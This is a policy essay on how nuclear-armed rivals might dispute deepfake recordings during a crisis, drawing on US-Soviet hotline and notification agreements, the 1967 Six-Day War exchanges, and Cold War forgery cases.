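# Confidence-building measures for synthetic media between nuclear-armed rivals

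## Confidence-building measures and the problem of a fabricated recording in a nuclear crisis

A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted many such measures after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and India and Pakistan later agreed on some of their own. Most of them deal with missiles, ships and troops, which a rival can see and misread. AI can now also produce convincing recordings of events that never happened, and governments have hardly begun to agree on how to dispute one with an enemy during a crisis.

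One such recording circulated on 10 May 2025, in the hours after India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase, while the two countries were still exchanging fire. In it, a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. Adan Mirza, a doctoral candidate in Islamabad, described the clip as a fake in *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025). She names no fact-checker who examined it, so the details are uncertain. *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025) documents a better-attested forgery from the same days.

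### What counts as a fake

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. People use the word "deepfake" more loosely. *Deepfakes, Trust & International Security* (Anand and Bianco, 2021), a conference report from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, applies it to any malicious synthetic media, including text. *Deep Fakes* (2018), by the law professors Chesney and Citron, uses it more narrowly for recordings in which a real person appears to say or do things they never said or did. The narrower sense is more useful here because a clip's influence in a crisis depends on who seems to be speaking.

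Fabricated content is the wider category. It covers any false recording, image or document that someone presents as real, whether or not they used AI to make it, such as an old video of a missile launch with a new date. Anand and Bianco recall that skilled retouchers doctored photographs for political repression in the twentieth century, which was slow work. AI made forgery easy, extended it to voices and video, made the results far more lifelike, and let forgers invent scenes and people. In 2021 Anand and Bianco still thought that the most sophisticated fakes were largely limited to states and well-resourced groups, but four years later Mirza wrote in Modern Diplomacy that casual users could clone a voice perfectly.

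The method of forgery matters to a government disputing a clip mostly because it determines what evidence could expose the fake. A fact-checker can expose recycled footage by finding the original, which isn't possible with a cloned voice because no original exists.

### Three families of measure

Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* quotes a standard UN definition of confidence-building measures as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation", to reduce military tension and to build mutual trust. The UN's broad list of tested measures includes officer training and limits on military exercises. Three types of measure are relevant to a disputed recording.

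Communication lines let two governments or militaries reach each other directly. The best-known is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963. Notifications are messages in an agreed form, usually sent beforehand, about an event that the rival could misread. India and Pakistan, for example, notify each other of ballistic missile tests. Joint verification is a check that both rivals carry out, or whose method both accept, such as the on-site inspections of military forces under the Vienna Document, which European and North American states adopted in 1990. Using any of these measures for fabricated recordings would extend it beyond its original purpose.

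Confidence-building measures are mostly voluntary. Puscas reports that this weakness is smaller than it looks, because a long-standing practice creates an expectation that it will continue, and a state that abruptly drops it draws a stern political reaction. That expectation would be much weaker for a measure that officials were trying for the first time during a crisis.

### How a fake reaches decision-makers

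The most visible way a fabricated recording can influence a crisis is by spreading on social media and television, so that people demand a response and leaders feel pressure before anyone has checked it. Mishra, in a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, sees the beginnings of this in the India–Pakistan crisis of February 2019. Leaders on both sides used Twitter to rally support, then felt compelled to manage their publics' expectations.

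Many public fakes die quickly, it should be said. When videos of burning or sinking American warships appeared during the US conflict with Iran in early 2026, US Central Command refuted them, according to GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*. An aircraft carrier that is still afloat is good evidence. On 1 November 2026 hackers broke into the emergency-alert apps of both Ukraine and Russia and sent out false warnings of nuclear attack. Wilkins (2026), in *Residents Horrified as Hackers Seize Control of Emergency Alert System*, recounts that Ukrainian officials soon shut their app down and that Russian officials announced that the situation was under control. In both episodes the authorities were correcting claims about their own ships or their own alerts. They did not have to convince an enemy of what they were planning, which is much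 harder. (A foreign observer could conceivably have taken a Russian order to seek shelter as preparation for a Russian strike.)

When a fabricated recording circulates publicly, the suitable measure is a notification between governments. The government whose officer appears in the recording tells its rival, in a format both have agreed on, that the recording is false and that no such order exists. The message is private, so neither leader has to back down in public.

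Impersonation inside an official channel is a different problem, because the forger wants to fool one person. A caller uses the voice of a minister or commander, and the official who answers believes he is talking to his counterpart. Modern Diplomacy mentions a British case from 2019 in which criminals stole $243,000 with a chief executive's cloned voice. States face the same trick with higher stakes, and Sokov, Shah and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reimagining Risk Reduction* that AI-generated audio and video will oblige them to revisit how they keep crisis channels resilient. Dedicated communication lines are the remedy, because an official who gets a strange call can hang up and ring back on a line whose other end he knows. But the line itself has to check identities, because a forger would be most believable there.

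False material can also enter intelligence assessments, where the public never sees it. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN report of a case from spring 2026. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials found the error shortly before the planned boarding, according to *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026). The error apparently came from the model rather than a forger, but a planted fake would have entered the assessment at the same point.

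Joint verification is the type of measure that addresses this route, at least in principle. The doubting government asks for data or an inspection, and both sides examine the same evidence. The case of the ship shows why this would be hard. China could not dispute a report it had never seen, so Washington had to raise the question, and doing so would have warned the ship that a boarding party might be coming. Sokov and colleagues want a standing system for requests for information and clarification between nuclear powers. If such requests were routine, a single one would reveal less.

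### How much time there is

*Night of Murder*, Lewis's essay on the 2019 crisis, gives a flight time to the United States of about thirty minutes for a Soviet intercontinental missile and about ten for a submarine missile on a flattened trajectory. The South Asian flight times are much shorter, at about seven minutes for a Pakistani Shaheen missile to reach New Delhi and less than six for an Indian Pralay to reach Islamabad.

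An accident provides a rough check on these estimates. In 2022 India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake, and Pakistani officers put its whole flight at 6 minutes 46 seconds, including 3 minutes 46 seconds in Pakistani airspace, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*. The warning in combat may be shorter. After the strike on Nur Khan, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming BrahMos cruise missile was nuclear, according to NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React*. This is a politician's recollection, and he may have had reasons to exaggerate, but even several times that long would leave no time for discussion.

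The American sequence allows a little more time. According to Technology for Global Security's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019), based on a workshop of nuclear and social media specialists, it takes at least thirteen minutes, and more likely fifteen, for satellites to detect a launch, radar to confirm it, officers to assess it and the president to hear a briefing and decide. Ordering and launching a reply takes another four to eight. That leaves seven to thirteen minutes to spare if the missile takes thirty minutes to arrive, and none if it is fired from a submarine and takes ten.

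Nobody is going to establish whether a recording is authentic while missiles are in the air, especially in South Asia, where Lewis thinks it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile arrived. The time available for checking it comes earlier, in the hours or days when each leader is guessing whether the other is about to launch.

Short flight times make that guessing more dangerous. Lewis argues that an attacker does best by going first, and that India in particular may feel compelled to hit Pakistan's launchers while they are still in their garrisons. Many Indian scholars reject that reading of Indian strategy. If it is even partly right, a faked recording of a general declaring a nuclear alert would be among the most dangerous, because an alert is when the launchers would start to leave.

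### Dumbacher's argument and the reply

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the fullest account of the danger in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), which works through the American chain of command. The president can order a nuclear strike, whether first or retaliatory, without anyone's agreement. US and Russian forces can both launch on warning, as soon as they detect incoming missiles, which leaves a leader only minutes to judge whether an attack is real. In that time, American officials check the warning against whatever else they have, including classified satellite data but also recent statements by foreign leaders, foreign news and social media. Officers and aides then decide what to pass up the chain and how to present it.

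At this point, a deepfake can act as a false signal of intent. An American leader who has just watched one might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an assault on an ally. In both examples the military activity is real, but the deepfake leads the leader to misread it. AI tools in the warning system could make the problem worse, she argues, because people with average familiarity with AI tend to defer to a machine's output.

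Her evidence mostly concerns how a fabricated recording could affect a nuclear crisis. She cites a 2022 deepfake of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons and a 2023 deepfake of President Putin declaring full mobilisation, but she does not report that either moved any nuclear force. She opens with the near-disaster of 1983, when the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged an alert to be false, but that alert came from an early warning system and involved no forgery. Slovic and Lin (2026) are also worried, and in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* they fear that current AI systems will overwhelm decision-makers with information. The head of US Special Operations Command argues in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) that simple AI tools are undermining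 leaders' confidence in digital information. These are informed opinions and do not show that a fabricated recording has ever moved nuclear forces.

One objection is that leaders rely on classified sensors and would not start a nuclear war over something on a phone. In the 2019 workshop report's version of this argument, commanders in a crisis have traditionally depended almost entirely on official, classified systems, and social media has influence only "at the margin". Some states, according to the report, require satellites and radar, which are physically separate, to confirm each other. This account still broadly holds for the United States. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes early-warning systems that use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches.

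The workshop's organisers called this a working hypothesis that might not be sound, and said they had adopted it to keep the discussion simple. Marginal evidence can still tip an assessment from "no attack" to "possible attack". Some nuclear states also have few sensors to rely on. North Korea has no long-range sensors, so its first warning of approaching bombers might be a social media post.

Classified information can also be false. In *Bum Dope, Blowback, and the Bomb*, Lewis (2020) argues that confidence in the immunity of elites to bad information "seems misplaced". His best example is RYAN, an operation that Yuri Andropov set up as head of the KGB to look for signs of an American surprise attack. None of his officers abroad dared to dissent, and RYAN produced fabricated reports that confirmed the Soviet leadership's fears. By the war scare of 1983, Andropov was leading the country and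 had come to believe in the threat himself.

The reply seems right that a clip by itself is very unlikely to persuade Washington or Moscow that missiles are in the air, because radar and satellites can check. But they cannot show what a general has just ordered or whether a test is the first move in a war, and a false recording could appear to show either. Dumbacher's argument is therefore strongest for the period before any launch, and for rivals whose missiles arrive too fast for sensors to be much use.

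### Why a bare denial says little

Suppose that the Indian government had heard the commander's clip and that Pakistan had called to say it was fake. Pakistan would say this if the clip was fake, but also if it was genuine and Pakistan wanted to hide the alert, so the call would tell an official in New Delhi very little. The denial would make an open threat less likely, because a government that had raised its alert level to frighten India would have no reason to deny it. But the official would worry most about a secret preparation, and the denial would not help him rule that out.

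Confusion of this kind arose on the same day without any forgery. Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons. According to Reuters' *Pakistan minister denies nuclear body meeting after offensive launched on India* (2025), the defence minister then told a television channel that no meeting had taken place and none was scheduled. An outsider could take the denial either as a correction or as an attempt to calm things down after a real signal.

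Deepfakes make a nuclear crisis worse even when nobody uses one. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the way deepfakes help liars escape responsibility for things that are true. A person caught on a genuine recording can call it fake, and the excuse becomes more believable as people see more fakes. A state could use this excuse if its real preparations leaked. An honest government's denial of a fake recording therefore becomes less believable, because its rival knows that a dishonest government could say the same thing.

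A denial is more credible when it comes with something a guilty government could not easily supply. Pakistan might have let India question the commander over a line that India trusted, or let someone both sides accepted inspect a garrison. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde (2025) looks to institutions rather than digital tools as the backstop against deepfakes, and arrangements like these would be institutions of that sort. Neither country had one for this purpose in the summer of 2025. Mirza wrote in Modern Diplomacy that July that India and Pakistan had not set up any way to share suspected AI content or cross-check doubtful reports with each other.

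## The historical record: US–Soviet hotlines and notification agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a way to dispute a fabricated recording. Between 1963 and 1988 they did agree on communication lines, notification duties and message forms for many other things that a frightened rival could misread. In June 1967, an American president used the hotline to dispute an invented story, the closest precedent in this record to a deepfake in a crisis.

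### A hotline made of text

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials took about twelve hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. They had barely prepared an answer when a more aggressive letter arrived. The two governments signed a hotline agreement on 20 June 1963 and opened the line that August.

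The Washington–Moscow hotline was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not a red telephone. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. A Finnish farmer once cut the cable. In the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online, each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its own leader. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each side gave the other four sets of its own terminals. The receiving side translated the messages itself and kept the original wording to check.

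Every message also went through a cipher machine from a Norwegian manufacturer that both sides accepted as neutral. The machine scrambled each message with a tape of random characters that operators used only once. Each government prepared the tapes for the messages it would send and delivered them to the other through its embassy. If the characters are truly random, nobody without the tape can read the message. The tape also helped to identify the sender, because a forger without a copy could hardly have produced a message that the machine in Washington would decipher into readable Russian.

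Operators at both ends test the hotline every hour, according to the U.S. Army's *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*. The first American test message was the typing-practice sentence about the quick brown fox, and the Soviet operators answered with a poetic description of the Moscow sunset.

The hotline was originally proposed as a telephone line. Officials chose text because a call between leaders could have made war more likely, through hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, awkward phrasing and bad translation, as Simon and Simon (2017) explain in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. Text gave each side time to consider its answer. Engineers in the 1960s could also hardly secure a voice line without revealing secret technology, and a telex was harder to tap than a telephone, a point the historian Bernd Greiner makes in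 DW's *Ukraine war*.

The 1963 hotline carried text, which is a decent defence against cloned voices, though it wasn't designed as one. The reader has no voice or face to recognise, so he has to rely on the machine, the tape and the office at the other end. Later upgrades weakened this defence somewhat. Satellite circuits came into use in 1978, and fax machines, added in 1986, let leaders send maps and photographs. E-mail with file attachments followed in 2008. Separate links now carry voice and video between the two presidents, and since the 1990s leaders have mostly preferred to telephone, according to The Moscow Times' *50 Years Later, U.S.-Moscow Hotline Still Relevant*.

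The governments left the hotline's subject matter open. In December 1962 American negotiators argued that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance the situations in which leaders might use it, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. They wanted it kept for emergencies that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy. A leader could therefore raise a fabricated recording on the hotline without an amendment to the agreement.

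### Disputing an invented story in June 1967

False information helped start the Six-Day War. On 12 May 1967 the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border, which was untrue. Egypt moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israel, and on 5 June Israel attacked. Simon and Simon point out that the hotline went unused throughout those weeks. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Premier Aleksey Kosygin sent its first substantive message on the day of the attack, and by 10 June he and President Johnson had exchanged 19 messages.

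The start was clumsy. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who was in the White House Situation Room that week, recalled in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* that the Russians asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine. Johnson's first message was then addressed to "Comrade Kosygin", apparently because the American operators had asked the Moscow operators for the proper form of address. The Russians wondered whether he was making fun of them. The confusion did no harm, but the two sides were learning the procedure during a war.

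On 6 June Cairo alleged that aircraft from American carriers had taken part in the attacks on Egypt. The Pentagon had already denied similar reports in a press release. That morning Secretary of State Dean Rusk called the charges "utterly and wholly false", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State*. About an hour later, in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson described the charge as "wholly false and obviously invented", complained that it had led to attacks on American diplomats in Arab cities, and asked Kosygin to tell Cairo the facts. To support his denial, he told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Soviet ships had been shadowing the carriers since 2 June, and the US fleet reported that those ships could confirm that the carriers had stayed at least 200 miles from Egypt, Syria and Israel.

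Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had joined the fighting. They had not, and the charge then disappeared from the Soviet media, according to Simon and Simon. Johnson's denial worked because Kosygin could check it with his own navy rather than take Johnson's word. Kosygin was also easy to persuade because he had never personally believed the story. The hotline probably still helped, since American diplomats had made the same complaint through ordinary channels with little effect, and Moscow took it more seriously when it came from the president.

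Kosygin did not tell Johnson what the enquiry had found, so the Americans went on rebutting the charge at the United Nations and through their Moscow embassy, and Johnson raised it on the hotline again the next day. By then mobs had attacked American embassies and seven Arab countries had broken off relations. Richard Parker, who was political counsellor at the US embassy in Cairo during the war, wrote long afterwards that many people, in the Arab world and outside it, still believed the United States had colluded with Israel. In *The June War*, he reports hearing the argument in its simplest form, that Israel must have had help and only the Americans and the British could have given it. A private message could change what Soviet newspapers printed but not reach people who already believed the story.

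The hotline worked more easily when Johnson used it to explain a real event. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and Johnson sent aircraft to the scene. He told Kosygin about the aircraft over the hotline so that the Soviet fleet would not misread their purpose. Thompson thought this use of the hotline was very successful and made a big impression on the Russians. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt, and this time he told Johnson he had done so.

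Two days later Kosygin sent an ultimatum over the same line. If Israel did not stop its advance into Syria within hours, the Soviet Union would take action, "including military". The line carried the original Russian, so Thompson checked it himself to make sure those words were there. Johnson's advisers did not know whether the Israelis were still advancing, as Kosygin claimed, so the CIA director tried to reach friendly governments that still had missions in Damascus. A television broadcast from the UN Security Council settled the matter by showing that Israel had accepted a ceasefire, which Johnson reported in his next message.

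On the evening of 6 June, Soviet operators sent a message at 6:07 p.m. Washington time and the president had it at 6:15, according to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. His answer reached Moscow at 8:28. On 7 June the round trip lasted from 8:18 a.m. to 11:25 a.m. Transmission took only a few minutes of each exchange, and translation, argument and drafting took the rest. Under the pressure of the ultimatum, the two leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours.

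A hotline is fast enough for the hours or days before a launch, but it can carry messages faster than governments can check the facts. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer Johnson's message of 6 June, and meanwhile his ambassador in New York had accepted a ceasefire on terms that Moscow had not intended. A government accused over a faked recording of one of its generals would need to find out what the general had really said before it used the hotline.

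### The 1971 agreement, article by article

The hotline let the two leaders talk but did not oblige them to report anything. The first such duties came in 1971 from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, where a working group dealt with accidents. The resulting agreement, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement, is short. Its text is in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971).

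Under Article 1 each party maintains its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. This has no bearing on recordings.

Article 2 of the 1971 US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement requires immediate notice of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident "involving a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon" if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The party whose weapon is involved must try to make it harmless. A faked recording of a general ordering an alert falls outside this article because it involves no possible detonation. A faked video of a nuclear explosion comes closer, since the detonation need only be "possible". But no actual weapon is involved, so it is unclear which party would have to give notice.

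Article 3 requires immediate notice when missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities", if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. It applies no matter who caused the event, which is useful because the forger in a crisis may well be a third party. The article would plausibly cover a cloned voice on a line that carries missile warnings, or false tracks fed into a radar network, but not a clip on social media, which does not interfere with any warning system.

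It is debatable whether even the cloned voice counts as interference, because the 1971 text does not define the term. A later US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities defined interference with command networks as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" their operation (United Nations, 1990). A false order sent over a working network might not meet that definition, since it hampers nothing. A government could use this reading to avoid giving notice.

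Article 4 requires advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond national territory in the direction of the other party.

Article 5 is the most promising for fabricated content. It applies to "other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents", in which each party must act so as to reduce the chance that the other misinterprets its actions. Each also "may inform the other Party or request information" when it thinks this would help to avert nuclear war. The agreement doesn't define an unexplained nuclear incident, but a faked nuclear alert arguably qualifies. Although no incident has occurred, the government hearing the recording doesn't know that, and from its side the alert is both nuclear and unexplained. The article also lets the asking party judge whether a request is warranted. On a good-faith reading, Washington could ask Moscow about a suspicious clip under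 Article 5 without stretching the text much.

Moscow would not have to answer, though, because Article 5 permits a request but creates no duty to reply or supply evidence. A party that wanted to cooperate would have a general duty to act in ways that are hard to misread, which might include keeping launchers in their garrisons while the two sides resolved the matter.

Under Article 6, the parties send urgent notices and requests over the hotline and can use any channel for other messages. Article 7 commits them to consult on how the agreement is working and to discuss amendments. These consultations are probably the easiest way to cover fabricated content, because the two governments could record an understanding that a clip of a supposed nuclear order counts under Article 5. Under Articles 8 and 9, the agreement took effect on signature and has no end date.

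### Navies, notification centres and missile launches

The next agreement came from the two navies, whose ships and aircraft had been harassing each other at close range. Smith writes in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs negotiated the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement in two nine-day sessions and kept it away from political attention. Ships that manoeuvre near each other use agreed international signals to show their intentions. According to FAS, each navy gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, and naval attachés in the two capitals pass on information about incidents. The two sides meet every year to review the agreement. The first review found a gap, and in 1973 the governments added a protocol promising not to simulate attacks on each other's nonmilitary ships.

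Those yearly meetings are a good model for dealing with fakes. When there is no crisis, officers could go through the past year's cases and agree on what messages each side should have sent. The signals are a poorer model, because they work only while the ships are in sight of each other and each captain can see whether the other ship does what it signalled.

A more elaborate system, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs), followed in 1987, with permanently staffed offices in Washington and Moscow. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had pressed for centres that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and also discuss doctrine. Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrower role, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023), and the centres became an exchange for notices that other agreements required. The scope and format of each notice are fixed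 in advance. American staff immediately translate incoming messages and pass them to the relevant agencies, and operators at the two centres contact each other over the line every two hours.

The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year, and by its tenth anniversary it had handled 15,000 notifications with many countries. Washington and Moscow later exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited their strategic weapons. According to the centre's director, it handled almost 5,000 messages in 2022, including those exchanged with other countries. Almost all of this traffic is scheduled treaty business. Service and miscellaneous messages, the category where an unusual message would most likely appear, numbered only 76 from 2017 to 2022.

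Gottemoeller and Zhukov use two cases to defend the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres (NRRCs). On 11 September 2001 the United States raised its forces to a higher alert while the military link in the Pentagon was down. The deputy secretary of state used the NRRC to tell Moscow about the alert and say it was "not directed at Russia". In 1995, by contrast, Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who ran the early warning system. The officers detected the rocket, and President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases from which they could order a nuclear strike.

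Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice through the Russian centre would have reached the right officers. That is plausible but untestable, and they concede that little public evidence shows that the centres have prevented any escalation. The Norwegian case shows that a denial has to reach whoever is judging the threat, and that a foreign ministry may not pass it on.

Among these cases, the 2001 message is the closest match to the denial of a false alert, but Washington admitted the alert and explained its purpose. The admission had a downside for Washington and Russian intelligence could have checked it, so Moscow had grounds to believe the explanation too. A government that denies an alert altogether can't give its rival those grounds.

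Giving notice of missile launches became the centres' most durable function. The protocol to the 1987 agreement, which the United Nations circulated, moved the launch notices required by the 1971 and 1972 agreements onto the new link. In 1988 the two governments promised at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, wherever it was heading. The agreement's text, reprinted in Russian Life (2009), requires the notice to go through the centres. The practice has continued even as much of the relationship has broken down. In November 2024 the United States notified Russia of a Minuteman III missile test, and Sokov and colleagues report that Russia gave notice when it fired its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although the 1988 agreement does not cover intermediate-range missiles like the Oreshnik.

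The other side can check a missile launch notice with its own sensors. If the missile flies at the time and place given in the notice, the next notice is a little easier to believe.

### New subjects for old channels

The two governments have expanded the use of these channels before. In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange information about malware and other dangers that appeared to come from each other's territory, so that neither would mistake them for an attack. Their computer emergency teams exchange the technical data, and Crypto Museum reports that the two governments made the NRRC responsible for setting up and maintaining the link. This is an incident channel, a line reserved for one kind of event. It runs on equipment that both sides already trusted and required no new building or treaty.

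The cyber notification channel has seen little use. Gottemoeller and Zhukov's figures show 26 notifications in the six years to 2022, including messages to European partners as well as Russia. One was an American report on the SolarWinds hacking campaign. A channel for disputed recordings would probably be used just as rarely, so its staff would need exercises to stay in practice.

Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, Barack Obama warned the Russian government not to interfere by hacking. Some press reports had him using the "red phone". The blogger Peter Koop, on whose work Crypto Museum draws, concluded that it was the cybersecurity link, but Crypto Museum itself thinks the evidence leaves several possibilities, including the NRRC and the hotline proper. Whichever it was, an American president had taken a complaint about political interference to a line meant for military or technical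 emergencies. It was a warning to stop, with no disputed fact for the two sides to settle, and it is hard to say whether it had any effect. (Washington and Moscow had argued over forged documents in the 1980s, but officials did that face to face.)

American and Russian forces in Syria set up a communication line to keep their aircraft and troops from colliding, and at first they used it for that. Over time, as Steins (2025) writes in *Securing the Signal*, the Russian side began to issue ambiguous threats on it, and each side came to doubt whether the other's messages were sincere. Eventually the Russians warned the Americans to vacate a position ahead of an attack. The Americans answered that they were staying, but the Russian side misread the reply, attacked, and suffered dozens of casualties.

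The equipment worked throughout, and both messages arrived. Steins blames the lack of shared rules about what the line was for. His account of the clash is brief, though, and a commander may have understood the American answer and gambled anyway. Either way, the threats made every later message less credible, because a side that has bluffed on a line is harder to believe when it uses the same line to deny a forged order. This is a good reason to keep denials on a channel that carries nothing else, or at least nothing coercive. The NRRC comes closer to that than the 1967 hotline did.

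### What still operates in 2026

New START expired in February 2026, but its notices had stopped in 2023. Russia suspended the treaty in February of that year, and the United States kept sending notices voluntarily until June.

The older agreements don't depend on New START. The 1971 agreement has no end date, and the 1972 agreement is a separate naval arrangement. After Russia suspended New START, both governments said they would keep using the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres for launch notices, and the November 2024 exchange shows that they did. Crypto Museum's account of the hotline, last revised in August 2026, describes a Pentagon terminal staffed day and night.

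Most of the traffic has gone. New START accounted for about 2,070 of the American centre's messages in 2022, and probably for most of what the two centres sent each other directly. Launch notices, service messages and regular tests remain. The operators still know each other's procedures, but the officials behind them handle far fewer notices than they did.

The events of 2022 suggest that routine notifications are more durable than calls between defence officials. For several months after the invasion of Ukraine, the Russian defence ministry refused to take calls from the Pentagon, according to Sokov and colleagues. That year the two countries' nuclear risk reduction centres still exchanged New START notices at close to their usual rate. Washington sent 1,182 and received 891. Accepting a call from an enemy's defence secretary is a political decision, but a duty officer can send a notice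 in a format both governments approved years ago without making one.

### What would carry over to a disputed recording

That kind of prior approval is the most valuable feature a procedure for fakes could borrow. If two rivals had agreed on the wording of a denial in peacetime, officials could send it without a minister's permission while the clip was still new. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest something similar for crises in general, a rarely used special notification that the receiving system would flag as urgent. Using the existing line would also make the sender hard to impersonate. Other pairs of rivals would first have to build the habit of exchanging notifications, and China has shown no interest in an NRRC with the United States.

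The right to ask would also carry over, but a government that relied on it would want the other side to be obliged to reply. In 1967, Kosygin had the answer Johnson wanted and could have sent it over the hotline, but he had made no commitment to reply and said nothing about his own enquiry.

Every success in this record concerned something a rival could observe, whether a carrier, a rocket or a flight of aircraft. Johnson could point to ships that Soviet crews were watching. That kind of checking would not carry over to a faked conversation. A leader accused of ordering a nuclear alert can point to launchers that have not moved, if the rival has satellites overhead at the right moment, but he cannot show that the conversation never took place.

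## The historical record: US–Soviet talks on forgeries and joint checks of disputed data

American officials spent much of the 1980s disavowing letters, speeches and memoranda that Soviet intelligence officers had forged. Some of the forgeries concerned nuclear war. Schoen and Lamb (2012), in *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications*, report that the KGB produced several documents in which Secretary of State Alexander Haig and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger seemed to want a first strike on the Soviet Union. They also suggest that the Soviet leaders who feared such a strike in 1983 may have believed their own propaganda.

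### How officials exposed the forgeries

In 1981 the State Department began chairing the Active Measures Working Group, a part-time committee with members from the CIA, the FBI, the Pentagon and the US Information Agency (USIA), which ran American information programmes abroad. "Active measures" was the Soviet term for manipulating foreign opinion, including by forgery. The group had fewer than twenty members and no budget of its own. American officials knew of four Soviet forgeries from 1980 and twelve from 1983.

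In July 1984 several African Olympic committees received letters, apparently from the Ku Klux Klan, that threatened their athletes at the Los Angeles games. Grammatical mistakes suggested a Russian writer but didn't prove it. The FBI had much better evidence, because one of its sources inside the KGB had helped to produce the letters, but publishing what he knew could have got him killed. US officials eventually found a way to release some of the evidence, and no African country withdrew its athletes. A government that disputes a deepfake could face the same problem, since its best proof may come from a spy or an intercepted call.

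In another case, a Czechoslovak press attaché in Washington asked an American official for a copy of an unclassified letter he had written to a US general. The official secretly marked the copy before handing it over. Two American publications later received a letter, supposedly by the same official, about a campaign to exaggerate the deaths at Chernobyl. The forgery failed because the forgers had replaced the text but kept the letterhead and signature, and with them the official's marks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Forgeries from Moscow* (1987). The attaché denied any part in the forgery but admitted sending his copy to Prague.

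The marked letter was a forerunner of the provenance record, the signed data attached to a media file that shows who made it and how it was changed. The letter worked because the forgers needed a genuine page to copy and did not know that this one was marked. A forger cloning a voice also needs a sample, but he can take it from any broadcast speech, and a hidden mark might well not survive the cloning.

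Forgeries sometimes did harm even when they were exposed quickly. In May 1987 a forged memorandum attributed to President Reagan, on White House stationery and with a copy of his real signature, ordered the creation of "Permanent Peace Forces" to intervene in Latin America. Officials in one Latin American country asked the Americans about it and soon learned that it was false. According to Schoen and Lamb, it still circulated widely in the region and stirred up anti-American feeling.

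### The AIDS story

The longest quarrel was over the claim that the US military had created the AIDS virus. *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India, published it in 1983. East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) recounts that the article did not produce the reaction the KGB wanted. The KGB tried again in 1985, and that September it told Bulgarian intelligence that it wanted foreigners to believe AIDS came from secret Pentagon experiments with biological weapons.

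East Germany's security service, the Stasi, helped the KGB with its AIDS disinformation campaign, and the two agencies used forged documents and unreliable experts. The historian Douglas Selvage describes the operation in The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation "Denver," the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*. Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin, wrote a paper with his wife that made the story look scientific, and the Soviet press agency Novosti spread it abroad. Schoen and Lamb counted the story in more than 80 countries and 30 languages in 1987 alone.

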